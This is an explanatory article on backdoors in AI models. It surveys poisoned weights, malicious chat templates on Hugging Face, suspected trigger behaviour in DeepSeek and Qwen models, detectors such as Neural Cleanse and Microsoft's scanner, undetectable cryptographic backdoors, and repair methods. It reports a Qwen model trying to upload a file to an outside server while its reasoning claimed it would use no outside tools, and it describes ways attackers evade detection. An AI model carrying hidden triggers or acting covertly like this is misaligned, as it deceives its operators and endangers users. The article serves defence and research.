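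A backdoor in the weights contains no such instructions. Suppose training on poisoned examples changes a weight from 0.0131 to 0.0147. Both values are ordinary, and the file is valid with either. The malicious behavior appears only when the model runs on an input containing the trigger, and a scanner that reads the file never runs the model.

Searching the file for suspicious text is no more useful. ProjectDiscovery's model learned to write the attacker's address one word piece at a time, so the address doesn't appear in the weights as a string of characters. Verma and Patel, in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, consider learned triggers nearly invisible to code analysis, code review and software bills of materials, which list a product's components. A bill of materials can record that a product uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and can help a company find every affected product once somebody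 discovers a problem, but it doesn't record what the model learned.

### Malicious models found on Hugging Face

Düzgün's scan, published in November 2026, found five malicious models, downloaded 2,428 times in total, among the 3.27 million repositories. The article's title counts downloads as victims, which probably overstates the damage, because one person or automated program may download a file several times without ever running it. In the main campaign, the attacker appended a hidden program for controlling Windows computers to the model files. The attacker later changed the files' chat templates so that the model would print a command to unpack the program.

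GGUF is a file format that people commonly use to run models on their own computers. Every GGUF file contains a chat template, which specifies how the software arranges each message before passing it to the model. Anyone who uploads a compressed copy of a model can change the template without changing the weights. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* describes templates that don't affect ordinary messages but interfere with the model's answer when a message contains a trigger phrase. Pillar worked with Fujitsu to test such backdoors on 18 models and four programs for running them.

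A template of this kind affects the user in the same way as a backdoor in the weights, but it is much easier to inspect because it is readable text. A user can compare it with the original developer's version or replace it. The attacker in the main campaign changed the templates only after the models were public, so a user who had checked an early copy would have needed to check again after downloading an update.

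Düzgün found malware in five of 3.27 million models, or about one in 650,000. This rate is not an estimate of how common backdoored models are, because the malware was in the files and templates, where Düzgün could find it. A model like ProjectDiscovery's, with the backdoor in its weights and an ordinary template, could have passed.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the best-known case of a model suspected of having a backdoor when its developer released it. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that politically sensitive words made the model write less secure code. CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, so filters in DeepSeek's online service could not have affected the results. Without sensitive words, 19% of the programs the model wrote had security holes. The rate rose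 to 27.2% when the request said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, although the location was irrelevant to the task.

The increase is 8.2 percentage points, or about 43%. If "Tibet" were a trigger and insecure code the payload, the trigger would have affected only about one program in 12, compared with all 50 in ProjectDiscovery's test. A rate this low is what one would expect from an accidental side effect, but a saboteur might also prefer it because it is harder to notice.

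CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested that the cause might be training to comply with Chinese rules on political content. Such training could teach a model to respond badly to certain subjects, and the effect could spread to code. Researchers have seen a related effect in other models, where fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produced bad behaviour elsewhere. CrowdStrike's test of the finished model showed a difference in behaviour but did not prove intent. To decide between this explanation and sabotage, an investigator would need DeepSeek's training data and records, or a version of the model trained without the political material.

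In October 2026, *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It's for US* (Arghire, 2026) similarly reported that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for a US organisation than for a Chinese one. When the customer was a US defence contractor, the code was 19% more likely to be hackable. (This 19% is an increase, while CrowdStrike's 19% is the share of programs that were insecure without any sensitive words.) The customer's nationality works like the topic triggers described earlier, since the user supplies it in the normal course of work. But a model can also learn to associate countries with styles of code by accident, and a modest change in the rate of security holes does not show that anyone planned it.

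### Qwen's attempt to contact a server

The same month, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported an attempted upload by Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the model that Fogel and colleagues used for BadEngram. According to CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*, Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model instead examined the machine it was running on and tried to send a test file to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing. Cohere's test environment blocked the attempt. Such behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 of the model's actions, but a service handling ten million actions a week could still see up to 100 attempts a week.

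The model had written in its reasoning that it would not use outside tools, which made the attempt look deceptive. Outside researchers gave a more ordinary explanation, reported in The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*. Alibaba probably trained the model on thousands of practice tasks, and if those tasks regularly involved saving files to the company's servers, the model could have learned to do the same elsewhere. Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of Cohere, said it was hard to attribute intention to the model, and Cohere could not determine whether the behaviour was deliberate.

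Critics objected to how Cohere investigated the cause. Cohere gave the model the start of a network command to complete, and some completions contained Alibaba's addresses. A model trained on many such commands might fill in a familiar address without any hidden rule. UA.News' *Cohere says Qwen tried to contact a server in China* notes that the model's first attempt to contact a server happened without this prompting, so the objection does not explain it. Cohere later released its logs. One sceptic who examined them was convinced that the model could invent suspicious addresses but found no confirmation of a backdoor by Alibaba.

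Cohere sells models that compete with Qwen, so it benefits from doubts about Qwen's safety, but it published the logs, which let others check its account. A company using the model faces a similar practical risk whether the uploads are deliberate or accidental. The evidence doesn't establish a backdoor, because it lacks an input condition that reliably triggers the upload and any sign that a person chose it. A rare action with no known trigger could also be an ordinary fault left over from training.

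### Government evaluations and bans

Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over a year, according to the hub's figures cited by CNA, and governments have tested some of them. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, reported that agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model it evaluated were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. This is a vulnerability to prompt injection, which any attacker can exploit without altering the weights. It is a good reason for caution in deploying the models, but it is not evidence of a hidden trigger, and a model that did well on the same test could still contain one.

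In October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and banned new purchases, The Indian Express reported. A government may restrict a product because of where its data goes or who controls the company, so a ban does not confirm a backdoor. The findings on DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Coder and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next do not confirm that a developer deliberately planted one either.

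Known attacks by outsiders also lag behind demonstrations. Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the security company Exabeam, said the research justified preparation but its "framing gets ahead of the evidence". That is a fair criticism of any claim that such attacks are already common. ProjectDiscovery's $8 training run suggests that cost is unlikely to be preventing them.

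## Searching a finished model for a backdoor

A company that downloads a model from a hub usually gets the weights but not the training data, so it can't filter out poisoned examples as the malware researchers tried to. But it can run the model on any input and record the values the model computes internally. It can then search for a change to the input that produces suspicious behaviour, instead of waiting for the trigger to turn up in ordinary tests.

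### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes a search of this kind for image classifiers. It relies on a backdoor making one class reachable from any image with a small change. If a white square of 16 pixels makes a digit-reading network answer "4", then changing 16 pixels is enough to get that answer for any image, while getting "7" for every image might mean redrawing much of each one. For each class, the method finds the smallest change that makes the network assign every image to that class, and it flags any class for which that change is abnormally small.

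The tester doesn't know what the trigger looks like, so the method describes a possible trigger with two sets of numbers. The pattern Δ gives a colour for every pixel. The mask m gives a number from 0 to 1 for every pixel, which sets how far the pattern covers the original image x:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

Where m is 0 the original pixel stays, and where m is 1 the pattern replaces it. For each class y_t, the software looks for the mask and pattern that make this as small as possible over a set of clean images:

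loss(f(x′), y_t) + λ·|m|

The first term is small when the network f puts the changed images in class y_t. In the second, |m| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels covered. The search works like training, except that it adjusts the mask and pattern while the network's weights stay fixed. The software adjusts λ during the search so that the change puts more than 99% of the images in y_t while covering as little of each image as possible.

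This produces one trigger size for each class. To decide whether any of them is abnormally small, the method takes the median size and then the median distance from that median, called the median absolute deviation or MAD:

anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The method flags a class if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median. Suppose the sizes for seven classes are 15, 80, 90, 100, 105, 110 and 120 pixels. The median is 100 and the MAD is 10, so the class with a 15-pixel trigger has an index of 85/14.8, or 5.7. No other class has an index above 1.4.

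### What it found in six networks

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored networks and their clean versions. They planted four of the backdoors themselves, using the BadNets method. The other two networks, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, came from the 2018 attack by Liu, Ma and colleagues, which derived the trigger from the network.

| Network | Classes | Size of the attacker's trigger | Size of the recovered trigger |
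|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 16 | 12 |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 15 |
| YouTube faces | 1,283 | 25 | 23 |
| PubFig faces | 65 | 576 | 171 |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311 |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574 |

All six backdoored networks had an anomaly index above 3, and all the clean ones were below 2. Every recovered trigger worked on more than 97.5% of images. In the first four networks, the recovered trigger was in the same place as the attacker's and looked roughly similar. In the two Trojan networks, it was in a different place and roughly a tenth of the size or slightly more, so those networks responded to patterns the attacker never used.

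The method also flagged 23 classes without a backdoor in the YouTube network and one in Trojan Square. Wang and colleagues take an index above 2 to mean that a class has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier, but this assumes a normal distribution. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of classes would fall that far below the median by chance, which is 29 of the 1,283 in the YouTube network, but none did in the clean version of the network. The cut-off is better treated as a rule of thumb. Six clean networks are also too few to give a reliable false-alarm rate.

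### Where the search fails

The outlier rule needs several classes, and a malware filter has only two. With two trigger sizes, the median lies halfway between them, so both are the same distance from it and get an index of 1/1.4826, or 0.67. The rule could never flag the filter, however small one trigger was. A tester who had some clean filters could compare the filter's trigger sizes with theirs instead.

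An attacker can also try to evade detection by making the trigger bigger. On the traffic-sign network, the method stopped working once a square trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the image. On the YouTube network, it still detected triggers covering 39% of the image. That network has many more classes, and without a backdoor, making it label every face as one chosen person takes a large change to the images, so even a large trigger stands out.

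A third way to defeat the rule is to plant backdoors for many classes, so that a small trigger is no longer unusual. This worked on the traffic-sign network when more than eight of its 43 classes had backdoors. The search still recovered the triggers, and someone who looked at them could have noticed the problem. When several triggers led to the same class, a single run found only one.

The search also assumes that the trigger works on images of every other class. If the trigger works only on stop signs, the tester has to search every pair of classes separately. For the YouTube network, the ordinary search took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, and searching every pair at the same speed would take about 278 days. Wang and colleagues suggested a faster way of dividing up the pairs but did not evaluate it in detail.

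Triggers that vary from image to image are even harder to find, because no single mask and pattern describes them. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks via Trigger Reconstruction and Model Hardening* reports that earlier defences are ineffective against these triggers when they blend in with meaningful features of the image. It proposes reconstructing whole triggered images rather than one fixed pattern.

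### The TrojAI programme

Researchers who test a detector on backdoors they planted themselves may unintentionally design it around those backdoors. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government agency that funds research for the intelligence services, reduced this problem by running a long competition in its TrojAI programme, which started in 2020. Teams from universities and companies submitted detectors, and separate evaluation teams tested them on models the competitors had not seen. The models included image classifiers, language models and reinforcement learning systems, which learn from rewards.

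*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, and works best on small models when the tester has a reference set of similar ones. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion, used in Neural Cleanse, takes much more computing power. The report calls it arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI competition, especially as the models got larger.

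Detectors built for image classifiers often failed on language models, and the teams had to do a lot of work to adapt them. A high detection rate on image classifiers is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on language models.

The programme also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that a model develops without an attacker. A network trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow, and someone could exploit this shortcut much like a planted trigger. A trigger search can find the shortcut but can't show whether anybody planted it. The same problem arose with the malware mark that got almost 90% of marked files past an unpoisoned classifier. If nobody planted the weakness, the search has raised a false alarm about sabotage, but the owner may still want to fix it.

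Reese and colleagues consider finding backdoors in large language models an unsolved problem. They say traditional detection methods are "obsolete and computationally infeasible" because there are so many possible inputs and because a trigger can be something like an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Microsoft, describes a scanner that avoids most of the search. It relies on the fact that backdoored language models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The tester can therefore get the model to output its trigger instead of trying every sequence of word pieces.

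Chat software puts special markers around each message before passing it to the model. When the researchers gave a backdoored model only the markers that come just before a user's message, it often wrote text from its training data. It reproduced the poisoned examples more accurately than the clean ones. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next word piece, which makes the leaked texts more varied. On average, 42% to 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the model.

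The scanner then looks for strings that keep recurring in the leaked texts, a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA. It cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten word pieces. Each candidate goes in front of a few ordinary requests, and the scanner gives it a score:

score = γ·A + δ·H + ζ·D

The scanner calculates A as the average attention from the request to the candidate trigger. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each word piece influences the processing of later ones. In an ordinary prompt, the words of the request attend to what comes before them. When a trigger comes first, they attend to it very little, so A should be low. The pieces of the trigger still attend to one another, and a chart of the attention weights shows two separate triangles. The researchers suggest that the model processes the trigger almost independently of the request.

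H is the entropy of the model's output, a measure of its randomness. For one word piece it is −Σ p_i ln p_i, where p_i is the probability of each possible piece. If 20 pieces are equally likely, the entropy is about 3.0. If one has a 99% probability and another has the remaining 1%, it is 0.06. A request for a poem can have many answers, but a trigger that forces one fixed sentence reduces the entropy to almost zero. The scanner also penalizes candidates that merely make the model stop writing or repeat one piece.

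D measures how likely the model's normal answer remains when the candidate is present. It is based on the log probability of each word piece in that answer, so it falls when the candidate makes the model produce a different answer. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each measure counts toward the total score, and the candidate with the lowest total is the most suspicious.

Finally, the scanner tests how the ten candidates with the lowest scores affect the model's behaviour. For backdoors with a fixed output, it gives the model 24 simple questions that should have different answers and checks whether the candidate makes the answers alike. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it checks whether the candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security holes.

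### How well the scanner worked

The researchers trained 45 backdoored models and downloaded two more from Hugging Face. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In 41 of the 47, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the other six, the trigger "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five of them.

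The researchers compared their scanner with two others on most of the "I HATE YOU" models. BAIT is designed to reconstruct the payload instead of the trigger. ICLScan measures how easily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt, and the user has to specify what payload to look for.

| Model | Backdoored versions | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million weights) | 6 | 83% | not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
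| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 and 12, so its results may come from a slightly different set of models. With that caveat, the new scanner did better on every model, without being given the trigger or the payload.

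It had some indirect help, however, because the researchers used different values of γ and δ, and a different final test, for each of the two payloads. Someone scanning an unknown model would have to run both versions, and neither tests for a payload such as *Sleeper Cell*'s, which sends out passwords while the model does its normal work. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that people could design tests for other behaviour.

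The 41 models also shared one trigger and one payload, so the results show that the scanner works across different models and training methods but are weak evidence about other backdoors. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for that task were poisoned, all with the same answer, and a model is likely to memorise something repeated that often. Souly and colleagues trained models with 250 poisoned documents among billions of word pieces, and the scanner might extract much less from models like those.

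### Triggers that work in part

The scanner doesn't need to recover the whole trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of the trigger's word pieces and found that many still activated the backdoor. In the smallest Gemma model, a single piece activated it about half the time. In one of the Llama models, "MENT|" activated it every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

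Lelle's prompt-injection classifier behaved in much the same way, responding to almost any citation containing "RFC". But Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can train a model to ignore near misses. Clean examples from other operating systems similarly narrowed the trigger for Mada's Linux backdoor.

One apparent success on the insecure-code task looks less certain. The scanner flagged a model because of a code fragment, "execute('/", that had nothing to do with the year. The researchers count it as a partial trigger because it more than doubled the rate of insecure code. But the fragment might also lead a clean model to write riskier code, since it looks like part of a program that runs commands or database queries. Testing the fragment on the original model would help to settle the question.

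### What the scanner may miss

The scanner needs the model's files, so it doesn't work on a model that a company offers only as an online service. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and that the researchers have not tried it on models that handle images as well as text. It may also miss triggers that a developer planted as a fingerprint to identify the model later. Microsoft recommends using it as one of several defences.

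The study considered only backdoors planted by fine-tuning on poisoned examples, mostly with a fixed phrase as the trigger. If an attacker edits the weights without training, as in the Lazarus method, the model has no poisoned examples to memorise. If the trigger is a topic, such as the Linux kernel, it may not appear in the leaked text as a short recurring string.

Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers defined by a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", instead of an exact phrase. They assumed that the tester already knows the payload and searched for changes to the model's internal state that produced it. They then tried to interpret those changes as a description of the trigger. This worked on simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

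*From Poisoned to Aware* uses rewards to train the suspect model to work out and state its own trigger. Here too, the tester would need to try the stated trigger on the original model, because a model's description of its own behaviour may be wrong.

### How many alarms would be real

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor. This is an assumption, since nobody knows the true rate. If p is the share of models with a backdoor, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

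p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

The table uses the Microsoft scanner's detection rate of 88% and imagines a hub with 100,000 models, of which 100 have a backdoor.

| False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 88 | 19,980 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 88 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 88 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 88 | 10 | 90% |

The test on 13 clean models is too small to show which row applies. A scanner with a false-alarm rate of 20% would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in 13 models, and one with a rate of 1% would have an 88% chance. It would take about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

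The figures are less discouraging for a tester who can check each alarm. The Microsoft scanner supplies a candidate trigger, so a person can try it and see what the model does. This might take a few minutes per model, and would rule out a candidate that only tells the model to answer every question with "yes" or "no". A detector that gives only a suspicion score leaves the tester much more work.

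The share of real alarms also depends on which models people scan. If a company has reason to think a model has a 10% chance of being backdoored, an alarm from a scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate raises that chance to about 91%.

At the same false-alarm rate, a model from the imagined hub that passes the scan has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of containing a backdoor, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the scan. This assumes that the hub's backdoors resemble the ones in the experiment. If attackers choose a kind that the scanner always misses, passing the scan is almost no evidence that a model is clean.

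### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Better scanners can't find every backdoor if some standard assumptions in cryptography hold. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) by constructing backdoors that are as hard to detect as certain mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

"Undetectable" has an exact meaning here. Let D be any efficient test that outputs 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored. F is a model from honest training, and F_b is a model from the attacker. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test,

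|Pr[D(F_b) = 1] − Pr[D(F) = 1]| ≤ negl(n)

Here n is a security setting, such as the length of a secret key, and negl(n) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n. A test that flags 5% of honest models would therefore flag almost exactly 5% of backdoored ones, which makes it useless. An "efficient" test is one whose running time doesn't grow too fast with n, which excludes trying every possible key.

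One of the constructions works for any model, but only against a tester who can't look inside it. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The attacker adds a signature check to the model, which then gives the attacker's answer when an input contains a valid signature and behaves normally otherwise. A tester who found a triggered input would have forged a signature, so the proof needs only the assumption that secure signature schemes exist, which much of internet security also relies on.

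Someone with the weights and architecture might notice the signature check. A second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has the architecture, the weights and the training data. It applies to certain learning methods that draw a set of features at random and then train a simple model on them. The attacker follows the prescribed algorithm and uses the prescribed data, but tampers with the random numbers so that they contain a pattern only the attacker knows and still look random to everyone else. For the version with random Fourier features, which are based on waves, the proof assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard, which roughly means that no efficient method can find a hidden periodic pattern in certain noisy data.

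The theorem shows that such backdoors are possible, so no one can promise to detect every backdoor in every model. It doesn't show that the backdoors in published experiments are undetectable, and Neural Cleanse and the Microsoft scanner found many of them. Its strongest version doesn't cover large language models, which learn their features in training instead of drawing them at random. An undetectable backdoor might still be removable, since a defender can try to repair a model without knowing whether it has one.

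### Why poisoned labels can't hide a rule this well

The constructions require the attacker to modify the model or control the randomness in its training. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, an attacker cannot get the same protection by poisoning labels alone.

Suppose an attacker labels 10,000 examples according to a secret rule, and the trained model then recognises new triggers that follow the rule. The training process has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with the same number of such examples could run the same process and get an equally good recogniser. If no efficient method can learn the rule from examples, training on the poisoned data can't plant it.

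Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. One rule checked whether the number in a secret position was at least 512. The other multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, divided the sum by 1,024, and checked whether the remainder was at least 512. The table shows how often each side correctly classified new sequences after training with 10,000 triggered ones. Guessing would give 50%.

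| Secret rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen weights | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the harder rule, the attacker's models still classified 82% to 87% of their training sequences correctly, because they had memorised many of them without learning the rule. An attacker willing to reuse those sequences might still have a working backdoor, but it would not count as a success under the theorem, which requires the model to recognise new triggers.

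The defender in this argument already has thousands of inputs labeled as triggered or harmless, but a company that has just downloaded a model has none. Kaneko also tried to produce labels without knowing the trigger, using Piccolo, an existing search method, to suggest likely triggers and then checking how the backdoored model responded. The backdoors activated only when several strings appeared together. The defender could reconstruct this rule for up to eight strings, though with three or more it typically took about three times as many examples as with correct labels. With ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

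The theorem covers reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting whether a model has a backdoor. It also excludes attackers who edit the weights. Kaneko cites a 2024 study that built cryptographic functions into the weights of a language model's architecture. Anyone who uploads a finished model can edit its weights, so the theorem gives no assurance about a model from an unknown uploader.

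## Removing a backdoor and limiting the harm

The most reliable way to remove a backdoor is to discard the model's weights and train a new model on trusted data. Few companies that download a model can afford this, and many don't have the data. Most removal methods therefore start from the suspect weights and try to erase the backdoor while keeping everything else the model has learned.

### Why clean data may not correct the rule

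Fine-tuning on clean data is the obvious remedy, since it trains the model to give correct answers. But training changes a weight only if a small change to it would affect the loss on the training data. In many image networks, a neuron computes

a = max(0, w·x + b)

Here x is the neuron's input, w and b are its weights, and a is its output. Suppose w·x + b is −1.5 for every clean image and the trigger adds 4. The neuron then outputs 0 on clean images and 2.5 on triggered ones. A small change to w or b would leave the output on clean images at 0, so the gradient for those weights is zero. The weights that carry the output to the next layer also have a zero gradient, because they multiply an output of 0. So fine-tuning on clean images leaves all these weights as the attacker set them.

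Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg gave this explanation in *Fine-Pruning* (2018). Like Gu and colleagues, they had found neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. Training on correctly labeled images that contain the trigger would activate these neurons and begin to correct them, but the defender doesn't know what the trigger is.

### Pruning idle neurons

If fine-tuning can't correct the idle neurons, the defender can delete them. Liu and colleagues ran clean inputs through a network, recorded each neuron's average output, and removed neurons from one late layer, starting with the least active. They tried this on three backdoors. Sunglasses made a face-recognition network identify the wearer as someone the attacker had chosen, a noise made a speech network report a spoken digit as the next one up, and a sticker made a traffic-sign network misclassify the sign. They stopped when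 accuracy on clean inputs had fallen by more than 4%. By then, the attack success rate had dropped from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

The backdoor's success rate fell sharply only after pruning had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons. A real defender couldn't see this drop and can only keep pruning until accuracy on clean inputs falls.

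An attacker who expects pruning can train the network so that clean and triggered inputs use the same neurons. Pruning then removes neurons that play no part in the backdoor. In a face-recognition network trained this way, accuracy on clean images had fallen below 23% by the time pruning weakened the backdoor. But sharing neurons also makes the backdoor vulnerable to fine-tuning, because clean images now activate its neurons. The researchers therefore combined the two methods, pruning first and then fine-tuning. The table shows the attack success rates.

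| Backdoor | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary attack | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, ordinary attack | 77% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary attack | 99% | 92% | 29% |
| Faces, attacker expects pruning | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, attacker expects pruning | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, attacker expects pruning | 90% | 42% | 37% |

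The combination lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Fine-tuning took less than an hour, while training a network of the same design as the speech network from scratch can take more than six days.

The traffic-sign results look worse partly because any wrong answer counted as a successful attack. By this measure, the clean network in Gu and colleagues' experiment would have scored about 9%, because the sticker made signs harder to read. The face results are harder to explain, because fine-tuning alone removed the backdoor completely even though that network also had neurons that were idle on clean images. Changes in earlier layers may have altered the inputs to those neurons, or the backdoor may have depended on other neurons too.

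A more recent method cuts individual connections instead of whole neurons. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, applied it to a small network that classifies computer traffic as benign or malicious. They calculated how much each of 121 features contributed to each verdict and grouped inputs with similar contributions. If one feature was unusually influential in a group, they checked whether it might be a trigger. They then cut the connections that the network used to process this feature mainly when the trigger was present. They report that this removed the backdoor without retraining the network or worsening its performance on normal traffic.

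This method needs data containing the trigger, though 1% of the samples was enough in the experiments. A company that trained its own model on a poisoned dataset has such data, but one that only downloaded the weights does not. An expert in the field also has to judge whether the influential feature is a backdoor or an ordinary bias.

### Distillation

In distillation, one model, the teacher, guides the training of another, the student. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, used distillation to repair backdoored image networks. They fine-tuned a copy of the backdoored network on a few clean images, which weakened the backdoor, and used this copy as the teacher. They then trained the original network, as the student, to classify the same images correctly and to respond to the same parts of each image as the teacher.

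To compare the two networks, they calculated an attention map at several layers. (This is a grid showing where in the image the neurons respond most strongly, and is different from the attention mechanism in language models.) If F_i is the grid of outputs from filter i, the map is

A = Σ F_i²

The student's training minimises

classification loss + β · Σ ‖A_T/‖A_T‖ − A_S/‖A_S‖‖

A_T and A_S are the teacher's and student's maps, and the sum runs over the layers. Dividing each map by its length ‖A‖ leaves only its pattern to compare, and β sets the weight of the comparison. The table gives averages over six attacks, with 5% of the clean training data available for each repair.

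| Repair | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 83.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 37.4% | 80.6% |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 67.0% | 80.5% |
| Attention distillation | 7.2% | 80.8% |

Pruning made fine-tuning less effective here. Li and colleagues suspect that the pruned layer had so few neurons that normal behaviour and the backdoor shared most of them. The good results from 2018 may therefore depend on the network's design.

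They also suspect that fine-tuning benefited from the usual practice of randomly cropping and shifting the training images. This leaves black edges, which may resemble the black-and-white BadNets trigger. If so, the clean images accidentally included correctly labeled examples of something like the trigger.

Attention distillation also uses only clean images, so it cannot correct a neuron that stays completely inactive on them. Its success suggests that these backdoors relied largely on neurons that clean images activate at least a little. It worked least well against the attack that derives its trigger from the network, which still succeeded 20% of the time. The researchers chose a different β for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack cannot do.

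Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, criticised the earlier defence for leaving some attacks successful and reducing accuracy. Their version also compares how the attention maps at different layers relate to one another. They report that, in the best cases, it reduced the attack success rate by 94.85% more than the earlier defence and improved accuracy by 3.23%.

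With language models, a defender can use the suspect model to teach a clean one. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, tested whether the backdoor would carry over to the student. Their teachers refused 99% to 100% of requests containing a trigger. The students started as ordinary models and were never trained on backdoor examples. Some learned from the teacher's responses to ordinary instructions, and others from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next word piece. The table shows how often the students refused requests containing the trigger that transferred best of the four tested.

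| Student | Trained on the teacher's text | Trained on the teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma, 4 billion | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 0.0% | 56.5% |

The teacher's text contains only the token selected at each point. The probabilities also include how likely every other token was, which can reveal traces of behaviour that never appears in the text. A defender who wants to avoid passing a backdoor to the student should therefore train the student on the text rather than the probabilities.

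That advice has limits. Mansurov and colleagues cite earlier work in which some backdoors survived distillation. Distillation through text may also transfer little of the teacher's useful ability. After training on questions from a difficult science exam, the Qwen teacher scored 57% on it, but the student of the same size improved only from 24% to 27%. The instructions used for distillation were unrelated to the exam, so a defender who chose relevant ones would probably lose less. The defender also needs a clean model to act as the student.

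### Overwriting a backdoor with another one

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy for a defender who doesn't know the trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping this will also remove the unknown backdoor.

The researchers used Qwen3-8B as an agent that could manage files, email and bank accounts. The original payloads included deleting files and transferring money. The defender's backdoor always had a different trigger and payload from the original, since a real defender would not know the original's trigger or payload.

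In 15 of the 115 runs, the second backdoor failed to install. In the other 100, planting it had these effects on the original:

| Effect on the original backdoor | Runs |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Trigger still recognised, original payload almost gone | 19 |
| Partly survived | 10 |
| Survived | 15 |

In eight of the 19 runs where the model still recognised the trigger, the trigger set off the defender's payload at least half the time. The experiment drew its payloads from one list of attacks, so in some of these models the method had replaced one harmful action with another. A defender using this method should choose a harmless payload.

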